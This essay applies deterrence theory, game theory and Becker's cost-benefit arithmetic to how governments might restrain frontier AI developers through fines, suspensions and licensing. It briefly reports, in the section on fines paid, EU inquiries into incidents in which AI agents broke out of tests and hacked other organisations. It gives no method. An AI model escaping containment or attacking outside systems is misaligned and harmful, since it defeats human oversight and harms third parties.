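# Deterrence and coercion as tools for restraining frontier AI developers

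## Deterrence, coercion and the AI developers they are aimed at

Deterrence means preventing someone from doing something by threatening to harm them if they do it. Governments deter burglars with prison, and during the Cold War they deterred each other with nuclear weapons. Can a government likewise use the threat of punishment to stop a frontier AI developer from releasing a model? Frontier developers are the organisations that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

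Using deterrence and coercion to restrain frontier AI developers became a practical question in 2026. In June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with approval for one customer at a time, because of security concerns, as Stan reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026). By the autumn Anthropic, itself a developer, had told California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that the state should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the federal government should have authority to halt the development of any model too powerful to contain easily, as The Business Times reported in *'Beyond our control'*. Whether such powers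 would restrain anyone depends on how threats work, which strategists began to study seriously in the nuclear age.

### How a threat works

Most of the vocabulary comes from Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied nuclear strategy. His *Arms and Influence* (1966) distinguishes brute force, which takes a thing from its owner, from coercion, which gets the owner to hand it over. Coercion uses threats, or limited harm and the threat of more, to change what another actor chooses to do. Federal agents would be using brute force if they walked into a data centre and cut the power to a model. If the government instead threatened to fine the company until its own engineers switched the model off, that would be coercion, and the decision would remain with the company. Tami Davis Biddle's *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for military officers and officials, emphasises this point,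 arguing that coercion always needs the cooperation of its target, however grudging.

Coercion comes in two forms. Deterrence aims to stop an actor from starting something. A law might, for instance, impose a heavy fine on any developer that releases a model without outside testing. Compellence, a term Schelling coined, aims to make an actor do something, or stop or undo what it has already begun. For example, the White House used an export ban in June 2026 to make Anthropic disable new models, as Wheatley reported in *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models following abrupt export ban* (2026).

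Biddle distinguishes deterrence by punishment from deterrence by denial. Punishment imposes a penalty after the act, as a fine for releasing an untested model would. Denial makes the act unlikely to succeed. A foreign developer that gives up a large training run because it expects never to get the chips has been deterred by denial.

Deterrence and coercion work only if the target believes both that the threatener would carry out the threat (credibility) and that compliance will spare it (assurance). A developer whose models run inside government offices may doubt that the same government would shut them off. Schelling treats assurance as half of every threat, since a target that expects to suffer either way has no reason to give in. A California government report of 16 November 2026 offers an example of assurance. It proposes letting state officials order an immediate halt to a model that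 poses an imminent catastrophic threat. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the danger and lift the order once the danger had passed, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The report is not binding, and the state has no such power today.

Two further points from Schelling's opening chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, apply to AI with little change. First, a successful threat never has to be carried out. If prison is meant to deter crime, a nearly empty prison is a good sign. Similarly, a regulator that never fines a developer may be very effective, or developers may be ignoring it entirely. Second, coercion requires room for a bargain, so the target must lose less by obeying than it would from the threatened harm. A demand for six more weeks of testing leaves far more room than a demand that a company give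 up frontier AI altogether.

### Why compelling is harder than deterring

Theorists usually regard compellence as harder than deterrence. In his chapter *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling starts with who has to move. A government that wants to deter a developer can write a penalty into law and then wait, for years if necessary, because the next move is the developer's. To compel a developer, the government has to act first and often has to keep up the harm until the developer yields, so it needs a harm that it can itself tolerate for that long. If it bars a domestic developer from serving customers, for example, it may lose its own use of the model while the ban lasts.

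A compellent threat needs a deadline, because otherwise the target has no reason to act today, whereas a deterrent threat applies whenever the target takes the forbidden action. But as Schelling wrote, "Too little time, and compliance becomes impossible". If engineers need a month to remove a dangerous capability from a model and are told to finish by Friday, they cannot avoid punishment by complying.

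The demand is also harder to state clearly. "Make this model safe" is vaguer than "Do not release this model" because it leaves open how safe, by whose test and against which kinds of misuse. This vagueness also undermines any assurance that compliance will be enough, because a developer that meets one demand cannot know whether a stricter one will follow. Schelling gives the example of an army told to fall back a mile, which has no proof that its opponent will not then demand another.

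When a company withdraws a model from paying customers on a government's order, everyone can see that it has given in, whereas a company that never launches a model can say that the model wasn't ready. Similarly, Schelling observes that the Soviet Union could hardly claim it had been about to remove its missiles from Cuba anyway.

Biddle cites the political scientist Alexander Downes, who reviewed five empirical studies and concluded that compellence succeeds about 35 per cent of the time. That figure comes from disputes between states, so it is at best a loose guide to how a company would respond to a regulator. It is also hard to compare with a success rate for deterrence because, as Biddle points out, when a state refrains from attacking, nobody can be sure that the threat was the reason. The state may never have meant to attack. The case that compellence is harder than deterrence therefore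 rests more on Schelling's reasoning, which I think is good, than on a reliable comparison of success rates.

A government can sometimes give a compellent demand the advantages of a deterrent one. Schelling's example is the American blockade of Cuba in 1962. The blockade could not remove the missiles, but it let the navy wait while the Soviet government decided whether its ships should sail on. A rule that developers need approval before release works similarly, because the model stays unreleased until the developer acts and the regulator can wait. Schelling also notes that a threat against something already under way is much like compellence, so a limit on training deters if it comes before a training run begins and compels if it comes during one.

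### Four things to restrain

"Stopping a model" can mean stopping its training, its internal use, its release as a service or the release of its weights. Training is the long computation that sets the weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Internal use begins when the developer's own staff put the model to work, for instance in writing code or helping to train its successor. In release as a service, outside customers send requests to a model that runs on computers the developer controls, and the developer can switch it off. In release of weights, the developer publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can copy, run and alter the model, and no one can recall the copies.

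Proposals differ in whether they restrain training, internal use or release. The staged launch of GPT-5.6 concerned release as a service. Amodei's November essay urged Congress to bar developers from using their latest models to train new ones for 60 to 90 days, which is a limit on internal use. He also said that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for a new model by at least six weeks. Restraints on training and internal use are generally harder to enforce through threats than restraints on release. Outsiders notice a public launch within hours, but a training run happens inside the company, and a threat has little force against an act that nobody would detect. The California report proposes to address this through licensed outside bodies, which would have enough access to test models continually and would pass unredacted findings to the state.

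A threat of later punishment suits some of these acts better than others. Schelling distinguishes an aggressor who advances step by step from one who commits a single irreversible act. A threat that fails at first may still stop a gradual advance, because the aggressor meets resistance, learns that the threat was real and can turn back. If the threat fails to prevent an irreversible act, "there is no second chance", and reprisals can only make the aggressor regret it and discourage the next attempt.

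Releasing a model as a service resembles the gradual advance. If a developer launches in defiance of a threat, the government can fine it for each day the model stays up, and the developer can end both the fines and the access by switching the model off. Some harm may outlast the shutdown, such as a cyberattack a customer has already carried out with the model's help. A daily fine achieves nothing once a developer has published a model's weights, because the developer no longer controls the copies. A large enough penalty might still deter publication, but the threat has to work the first time, so a government worried about weights has more reason to rely on denial and on checks before release. Training and internal use fall somewhere between these two cases, because a company can halt either but keeps whatever its researchers have learned.

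### Who threatens whom

A state has its widest choice of threats against a company on its own territory, where it has courts, police and licensing powers. Against a foreign company it has to work at a distance, by closing its market or cutting off supplies. Schelling describes a case of cutting off supplies from June 1945, when French troops had occupied part of northern Italy against American wishes. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew, and it withdrew. A government could use advanced chips in the same way today. Amodei has backed three bills to tighten American export restrictions on such technology, one of which would require closer tracking of Nvidia's chips abroad. But a restriction that stays in force whatever the foreign developer does is denial, and it becomes compellence only if the government offers to lift it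 in return for something.

States also threaten other states, and no common court stands above the two sides. In her introduction to the 2020 edition of Schelling's book, Anne-Marie Slaughter gives the example of American trade sanctions on China, which were set to increase on a fixed date. She writes that China made concessions but had not kept to them. A state that wants a rival government to restrain that country's AI developers would face the same problem, because it needs the restraint to last after the pressure ends.

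### Why developers press on

Developers already know that their work is risky. On the day of Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers continue to build because they have rivals. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" among American companies that are rarely more than a few months apart. An opinion article in the Financial Express argues that every company may prefer a more cautious industry, but none wants to be the only cautious company.

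Game theory offers two models of this situation, and they point to different remedies. Suppose that developers A and B each choose either to wait for more safety work or to race ahead. The numbers below are illustrative, with A's payoff first and higher numbers better. In a prisoner's dilemma they look like this:

| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

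If B waits, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by waiting. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by waiting. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same holds for B, so both race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had waited. Trust does not help, because A would gain by racing even if it were certain that B would wait.

Changing the payoffs does help. Suppose a government takes 2 points from any developer that races. If B waits, A now gets 2 points for racing and 3 for waiting; if B races, A gets 0 for racing and 1 for waiting. Waiting is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both wait. Any penalty above 1 point would have this effect. Neither developer is penalized, and both end up better off than they would without the penalty. That gives a company an honest reason to ask for rules that bind both it and its rivals. It may also have other reasons. According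 to the Financial Express article, costly rules could entrench the largest companies by keeping smaller ones out.

The other model is the stag hunt, named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. One change separates it from the prisoner's dilemma. Racing past a rival that waits is now worth less than waiting together, perhaps because the winner fears losing control of what it has rushed to build:

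| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now A does best by copying B. If B waits, A gets 4 by waiting and 3 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by waiting and 2 by racing. Both waiting and both racing are stable outcomes, and A's choice depends on what it expects B to do. Let *q* be the probability A assigns to B waiting. A's expected payoff is 4*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 3*q* from waiting and 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + *q* from racing, so waiting is better whenever *q* is above one half. A will therefore wait without any change to the payoffs if it is confident enough that B will wait. A threat can still help, since a fine of half a point for racing lowers the confidence A needs from one half to one quarter.

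Developers' public statements don't settle whether they are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. A company in a stag hunt would sincerely say that it will slow down if others do, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would gain by saying the same thing, since it profits when its rival waits. Conduct is better evidence. No developer in a strict prisoner's dilemma would ever wait alone, so Anthropic's announcement of a delay that its own chief executive considers costly is some evidence for a stag hunt. That evidence is modest, because OpenAI had recently delayed work too, and a company may pause for reasons of its own, such as weak security. Which game they are in may also depend on the length of the delay, since a developer willing to give up six weeks might not give up a year.

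### Mutual assured destruction

The best-known system of threats between rivals is mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear condition in which each side can destroy the other even after a surprise first strike. The strategist Donald Brennan coined the term in 1962 and meant the acronym as a criticism. MAD depends on this ability to retaliate, called second-strike capability. Without it, a state might hope to win by destroying its enemy's weapons on the ground. Submarines armed with nuclear missiles largely removed that hope, because an attacker could not expect to find and sink them all at once. Shelters and missile shields can make the balance less stable, since a state that expects to survive retaliation has less reason to fear it. MAD is also a very pure form of deterrence by punishment. Retaliation would not save the country that had been attacked, so the threat is useful only if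 it prevents the attack. A proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) adapts the idea to AI, replacing nuclear retaliation with sabotage of a rival's AI projects.

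## How large a penalty must be to outweigh the gain from release

In the prisoner's dilemma above, a fine of just over one point was enough to make both developers wait because the government always imposed it. Real regulators miss some breaches and lose some cases, so a developer will discount a fine by its chance of escaping it. The economist Gary Becker set out the arithmetic in *Crime and Punishment* (1968).

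### Becker's condition

Becker assumed that people break a rule when they expect to do better by breaking it than by spending their time and resources on something else. Suppose an offence brings a gain *G*, the penalty on conviction is *F*, and the chance of conviction is *p*. An offender who is caught ends up with *G* − *F*, and one who escapes keeps *G*. On average the offence is worth

*p*(*G* − *F*) + (1 − *p*)*G* = *G* − *pF*

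A developer that wants to launch a model before the rules allow it will therefore wait only if *pF* is greater than *G*. This assumes that the developer cares only about the average result. Becker's own formula also covers people who like or dislike risk, and it implies that those who like risk respond more to a given percentage rise in the chance of conviction than to the same percentage rise in the penalty.

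*G* is the profit from releasing now minus the profit from releasing later, since a developer that waits can still launch the model. *F* is the monetary value of everything the developer loses if the regulator wins, and *p* is the probability of that happening. A public launch is easy to notice, so *p* depends mainly on whether the regulator acts and succeeds. If a regulator pursues 9 in 10 breaches, proves 8 in 10 of the cases it pursues and successfully defends 7 in 10 of those findings in court, *p* is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about one half, so the penalty must be at least twice the gain.

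The penalty can be smaller if the regulator also takes away the gain. In a version of the model that FindLaw describes, a convicted offender loses the proceeds as well as paying the penalty. The condition becomes *pF* > (1 − *p*)*G*, where *p* is the probability of conviction, *F* is the penalty and *G* is the gain. When *p* is one half, the penalty only has to exceed the gain, rather than twice the gain.

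Since only the product *pF* matters to a risk-neutral offender, a government can save money on enforcement by catching fewer offenders and punishing them more heavily. Becker saw a limit to this, because judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very severe. English law in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries prescribed death for many lesser crimes, but the authorities seldom carried it out. AI laws add another limit by capping the fine, so even a fine that is certain to be imposed cannot outweigh a gain larger than the cap.

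### How competition raises the gain

A developer without rivals would lose some revenue by waiting, but it would have a better model to sell. With rivals, it may also lose customers for good. In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, a preliminary paper that has not been peer reviewed, Qi (2026) models two firms whose products improve with time. The first to release takes more than half the market, and if both release together they split it equally.

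In Qi's numerical example, a firm that launches just ahead of its rival gets 70 per cent of the market instead of 50, and the rival gets 30. A one-day head start can therefore be worth far more than one day's sales. Each firm has a reason to release slightly earlier than the other, and both end up releasing after 0.38 units of time, whereas a firm with no competitor would have waited until about 2.4. Adding more firms makes release earlier still.

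A rule that binds every developer can lower the gain from release (*G*) as well as raise the penalty (*F*), because a developer that expects its rivals to wait loses less by waiting. A fine that applies to only one developer does not lower *G*.

### What the laws allow

The EU's AI Act contains the largest penalty written specifically for frontier developers. Its *Article 101* caps fines for providers of general-purpose AI models at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage therefore sets the maximum once turnover exceeds €500 million. Freshfields, a law firm, interprets turnover here as that of the whole corporate group.

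The Commission can fine a developer if it finds that the developer intentionally or negligently broke the Act's rules on such models, withheld or misstated information, refused access to a model the Commission wanted to evaluate, or ignored a measure the Commission had requested. The rules require providers of the most advanced models to address risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

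Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may also request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. However, developers do not need approval before they launch, and Article 101 sets the same 3 per cent ceiling on the penalty for ignoring such a request. If keeping the model on the market is worth more than that, Becker's condition fails for the withdrawal request, as it did for the original release. A developer that kept refusing would risk further penalties, and Article 101 mentions periodic payments but gives no daily rate.

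American state laws mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Violations include failing to publish a required document, failing to report a safety incident and making a false statement. The law goes beyond disclosure by also penalizing a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework. A company that has promised not to release a model before a certain test can therefore be fined for breaking that promise, though the company itself decides what to promise.

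California legislators had considered heavier penalties. Changes to SB 53 cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. An earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have allowed penalties of up to 10 per cent of the cost of training compute for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, the maximums would have been $100 million and $300 million.

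New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. If a large developer fails to file a required report or makes a false statement, the state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the governor's announcement (EIN Presswire, *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*). A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year (The National Law Review, *New York RAISE Act*). Companies above that threshold have heavier duties, but the maximum fine is the same whether their revenue is $1 billion or $70 billion.

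The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that Illinois's SB 315 starts at the same time and adds independent audits to similar duties, but gives no figure for SB 315's penalties. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that neither California's law nor New York's lets regulators halt a release. A developer that files honest reports and follows its own framework can launch a dangerous model without violating either law.

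### Has anyone paid?

The Commission does not appear to have fined any developer under the AI Act. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In October it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had broken out of tests and hacked other organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information". Before it can fine either company, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

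Each of these steps affects *p*. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents at all, and Bloomberg notes that it exempts some research. This doubt should matter more for training and internal use than for release, since a model that customers can buy is plainly on the market. Even for released models, the Act does not specify how much a developer must reduce a risk or how to measure the reduction, a gap that Just Security criticises. A developer can therefore argue that it did enough. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders, which complains that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations and asks the EU to build the capacity to check them.

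There are also reasons to put *p* well above zero. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and can request access to it, including its source code. It has also shown that it will fine large foreign companies under a related law, the Digital Services Act. In July 2026 it fined the Chinese marketplace AliExpress €550 million for not doing enough to stop sales of illegal products, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). ChatGPT now falls under the same law, so OpenAI could be fined up to 6 per cent of its global revenue for failing to remove illegal content, twice the maximum percentage for failing to control the risk of a catastrophe.

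New York and Illinois cannot have fined anyone yet under their laws, which take effect in 2027. The Paypers' survey of state rules mentions no fine under California's law, which is weak evidence that there has been none.

### A worked example

In an illustrative case, a developer had turnover of $20 billion last year and now earns revenue at a rate of $70 billion a year. Its maximum fine under the AI Act is 3 per cent of last year's turnover, or $0.6 billion. A new model would increase its revenue by a tenth, or $7 billion a year, which is about $19.2 million a day. The fine therefore equals the gain from releasing the model about 31 days early. If the chance of being fined is one half, the expected fine equals the gain from about 16 days. On these assumptions, a developer that could launch two months early would do better to launch and risk the fine.

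The result depends heavily on how fast the developer is growing. Let *T* be last year's turnover, *R* the present yearly rate of revenue and *m* the share that the new model adds. The number of days at which the expected fine equals the gain is

365 × 0.03 × *p* × *T* / (*m* × *R*)

At last year's revenue of $20 billion, a certain fine would have cancelled the gain from about 110 days of release. Revenue has since grown to three and a half times that amount, so the same fine now cancels the gain from only 31 days.

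Some of the assumptions understate the fine's effect. The calculation counts all revenue as gain, but if half the new revenue went on serving customers, the 31 days would become about 63. The maximum fine could also be higher, depending on what "preceding financial year" means. If it means the year before the Commission's decision, and the developer earned $70 billion in that year, the maximum rises to $2.1 billion and cancels the gain from about 110 days. Other assumptions overstate the fine's effect. The Commission must keep a fine proportionate, so the fine for many breaches would be below the maximum. And if launching ahead of a rival let the developer keep an extra 1 per cent of its present revenue for a year, that would be worth $0.7 billion, more than the whole fine.

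The same developer would hardly notice the state penalties:

| Law | Maximum penalty | Early release with the same value | Can officials stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $0.6 billion | 31 days | Yes |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 75 minutes | No |
| New York RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 75 minutes | No |
| New York RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | Under 4 hours | No |

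The comparison is a little unfair to the states, because their laws do not forbid early release. A developer that breaks them avoids the cost of writing a report or the embarrassment of publishing it, and a $1 million penalty may well outweigh that.

A bill proposed by New York lawmakers, known as RAISE Act 2.0, would set fines of up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, so a repeat violation could cost $90 million over 30 days, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. The total fine grows as a violation continues, but the daily fine still has to exceed the daily gain. Over the same 30 days, the developer in the example would take in $575 million from its new model. Keeping the model up for longer would increase both sums in proportion, so if these fines applied to an unlawful release, they would remain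 smaller than the revenue however long the release lasted.

### Suspending the product

The cost of a suspension rises with the developer's revenue. Suppose the developer in the example gains $575 million by releasing its model 30 days early, and the regulator responds by suspending its existing products, which earn $192 million a day. A three-day suspension cancels the gain if it is certain to be imposed, and a six-day suspension does if the chance is one half. If the developer were twice as large, the gain and the daily loss would both double, so three days would still be enough when suspension is certain. If the regulator suspended only the new model, it would need to keep it off the market for 30 days, or 60 if the chance of suspension were one half.

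A regulator that controls only part of the market would have to suspend products for longer to outweigh the same gain. If a fifth of the developer's revenue came from the EU, a European suspension of all its existing products would have to last 15 days instead of three. Qi notes a related weakness of EU rules, that developers may release earlier in places without them.

Suspension also hurts people who have done nothing wrong. Becker counts the social cost of a fine as roughly zero, because someone else receives what the offender pays, whereas imprisonment costs society more than it costs the prisoner. Suspending an AI service is closer to imprisonment, because hospitals and businesses that rely on the service lose it too, and the government may as well. A regulator that fears these effects may act less often, which lowers *p*, much as severe sentences made English courts reluctant to act.

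### Penalties after a catastrophe and approval before one

Calculating the right fine may seem pointless if a model could kill thousands of people, since no fine paid afterwards can make up for those deaths. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* reports that New York's law defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, a thousandth of that damage threshold.

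A penalty can prevent a harm without matching it in size. Becker distinguishes punishment that deters, which must exceed the offender's gain, from punishment that fits the crime, which must equal the damage. If the probability of punishment, *p*, is one half, a fine of $1.2 billion would outweigh the $575 million gain from releasing 30 days early, even if the model might do a hundred times as much damage.

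The objection is stronger against a law that punishes only the catastrophe itself. Suppose the developer thinks that releasing early has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one. To outweigh the same gain, the penalty would have to exceed $575 billion, more than eight years of the developer's revenue, and limited liability would prevent most of it from being collected. If the developer is overconfident and puts the chance at 1 in 10,000, the penalty would have to be ten times larger. A fine for releasing a model without the required safety work, such as those in the AI Act, avoids this problem because it applies whether or not anything goes wrong.

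The main argument for licences and prior approval is that even a well-designed fine will sometimes fail to deter, and by then the harm has happened. Just Security proposes that governments license training runs above a set amount of computing and let regulators test models before release and withhold those that pose unacceptable risks. Since August 2023, China has required generative AI services to pass a filing procedure and a security assessment before they launch, according to Qi.

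Becker's condition still applies under a prior approval regime, since a developer could launch without approval. Requiring approval mainly raises *p*, because proving that a developer had no approval is much easier than proving that its safety work was inadequate. If a licence is also the only way to get enough chips, the government is relying partly on denial, and the size of the fine matters less.

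Qi's model gives some support to acting before release. Taxing every release by the amount of harm the AI model does moves the launch date from 0.38 to 0.78, when the best date for society is 2.64. The tax closes 54 per cent of the gap in social welfare, but less than a fifth of the gap in time. A minimum quality standard closes the whole welfare gap. This overstates the standard's advantage, because Qi assumes that firms obey it and that the regulator knows where to set it. In practice, the penalty for ignoring the standard has to exceed the gain from doing so, which may be larger than the harm on which the tax is based. Qi also observes that the EU has struggled to specify its technical standards, and that a standard nobody can define precisely may become a simple delay.

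If the regulator freezes an AI system for a fixed review period, a firm that wants to launch on a given date has to submit it earlier, and the public gets a less finished system on the same day. In Qi's model, this lowers welfare below what it would be with no rule. A waiting period raises welfare instead if developers may keep improving the system during it. A regulator could also approve systems when they pass a test, however long that takes, so that developers gain nothing by submitting unfinished ones.

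## How companies differ from states as targets of threats

Schelling wrote mainly about threats between states, which have armies and answer to no common court. A frontier developer has no army and is subject to a government's laws, so it is easier to coerce in some respects. But companies have protections that states lack, such as limited liability and the right to sue.

### Where companies are weaker than states

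A government can fine a company, search its offices and arrest its executives, and the company cannot answer with force. This makes threats against companies easier to believe than threats against states. A president who threatens a nuclear strike puts his own cities at risk, so the enemy may doubt that he would carry it out. A regulator that suspends a model takes smaller risks, such as a lawsuit or angry customers.

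Developers also depend on things that governments control or can influence. The Cairo Review's June 2026 analysis *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* lists chips, power, permits, government contracts and access to foreign markets. Developers increasingly rely on a few cloud companies for computing, and governments can put pressure on those companies or get information from them. In June, Amazon's cloud division reportedly alerted American officials to a possible way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 model.

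Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, writes that foreign nationals make up as much as half of the research staff at frontier developers (Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*). A government could threaten to withhold the visas these researchers need, though those it turned away might go to work for a foreign rival.

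Dependence on capital makes a company easier to hurt but can also make it harder to persuade. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade and cannot cancel about 80 per cent of that, according to *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October opinion article in Common Dreams. The part it cannot cancel averages about $41 billion a year, which Anthropic owes whether or not it has a model to sell, so a suspension would hurt quickly. The article instead argues that such commitments give a company a powerful reason never to pause, and both can be true. A threat of suspension would probably win a short delay, but a long delay could cost the company as much as the punishment, which would leave it little reason to comply.

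### How companies can resist

A company can challenge a penalty in court, which lowers the chance that it will pay. But courts also make the government's assurances more believable, because a developer that has complied with an order can ask a judge to lift it. A state that gives in to another state has nobody to enforce the bargain.

Companies can also lobby to change the rule. Foreign governments lobby too, but unlike companies, they do not employ legislators' constituents. Ball doubts that a body licensing AI models could withstand political pressure from the industry or from groups opposed to AI.

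Unlike a state, a company can move its work abroad. This is harder for a frontier developer than for most software companies, because it needs huge data centres and a government that controls chip exports can limit what it builds elsewhere. Moving might also provoke the government. An article in the Cairo Review lists a major loophole in offshore computing among the events that could push Washington towards much tighter control. Customers can switch to foreign models more easily than developers can move. The same article argues that unpredictable American intervention makes openly published Chinese models more attractive, and threatening an American developer does not restrain those models.

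A government may also need the company it is threatening. The National Security Agency reportedly uses Anthropic's Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities, to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. If the government crippled Anthropic, it would lose that help.

### The judgment-proof problem

Limited liability means that shareholders can lose no more than they have invested, so a company may cause far more harm than it could pay for. Economists call a party judgment-proof if it cannot pay a court judgment in full. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied how this affects the incentive to be careful.

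Suppose a precaution costs *c* and lowers the chance of an accident by *d*. The accident would do harm *H*, and the company has assets *A*. The precaution is worthwhile for society if *dH* is greater than *c*. But a company that must pay for the accident can lose no more than *A*, so if *A* is less than *H*, it takes the precaution only if *dA* is greater than *c*.

For example, a developer with $200 billion in assets could spend $400 million on a safety measure that lowers the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 1,000. The measure saves society $1 billion on average but saves the developer only $200 million, so the developer does better without it. Only a developer with more than $400 billion in assets would have a financial reason to pay for it.

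The incentive is even weaker for measures that would limit the damage from an accident without preventing it. If the developer reduced the harm from $1 trillion to $500 billion, it would gain nothing, because either sum would bankrupt it. But judgment-proof companies can also take too much care. Money spent on precautions is no longer there for victims to claim, so victims in effect bear part of the cost, which can lead a company to overspend. According to *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, companies never overspend on precautions that only reduce the size of the harm.

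*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests judging how close frontier developers are to being judgment-proof by asking whether they could pay about $20 billion in damages, roughly what insurers could cover. The largest probably could. Common Dreams puts Anthropic's expected valuation near $2 trillion, but that figure reflects the profits investors expect, and a disaster caused by the company's model would destroy much of it just as the claims arrived. The problem is worse for small companies. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes young companies that sell automated legal help to thousands of people but could not cover a fraction of the losses from a systematic error.

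The judgment-proof problem matters much more for damages after a catastrophe than for the fines in the previous section, which a large developer can easily pay. One remedy is to require companies to hold a minimum level of assets or buy liability insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that insurance tends to improve incentives when the insurer can observe how careful its customer is, and weakens them when it cannot. Such requirements may also shut out companies that have few assets but would do more good than harm.

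*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes liability rules for AI modelled on those for nuclear power. The developer alone would be liable for a catastrophe, even if it had not been careless. The law would cap its liability well above what it could be expected to pay from its own funds, and require it to carry insurance. This would make more money available to victims than bankruptcy would, but the developer would still not take into account any harm above the cap.

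### The evidence on corporate crime

Companies break the law often enough for researchers to study what deters them, which is not possible for nuclear war. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) pooled 80 results from 58 studies of corporate offending. It compared laws, punitive sanctions such as fines, regulatory policies such as inspections, and combinations of these. Among the single measures, only regulatory policy significantly reduced offending by companies, and only in some kinds of study. Combined measures consistently deterred both companies and individuals.

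*Corporate Crime Deterrence*, an earlier report by the same team (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), gives the size of each effect. Some of the studies it covers measured the correlation between enforcement and compliance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Others compared two groups and expressed the difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely results vary. The table shows the results for companies observed at a single point in time. Positive numbers mean less offending.

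| Measure | Type of result | Number pooled | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | Group difference | 5 | 0.02 | 0.00 to 0.04 |
| Punitive sanctions | Correlation | 10 | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Punitive sanctions | Group difference | 5 | 0.20 | −1.10 to 1.50 |
| Regulatory policy | Correlation | 18 | −0.06 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
| Regulatory policy | Group difference | 8 | 0.87 | 0.44 to 1.30 |
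| Combined measures | Correlation | 6 | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

The effect of combined measures is small, since a correlation of 0.11 accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation in offending. The effect is also hard to distinguish from that of punitive sanctions alone, because the two confidence intervals overlap almost entirely. The fact that only the combined result is statistically significant does not show that combining measures works better. Simpson and colleagues say the difference may come from the kinds of study in each group.

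One set of studies found that regulatory policy had a large benefit, while the other found a slight harm. Simpson and colleagues speculate that heavy regulation may provoke defiance. A simpler possibility is that agencies more often inspect companies they already suspect, which would make inspections look harmful even if they worked. Studies with weaker designs, such as those without statistical controls, were also more likely to find a deterrent effect.

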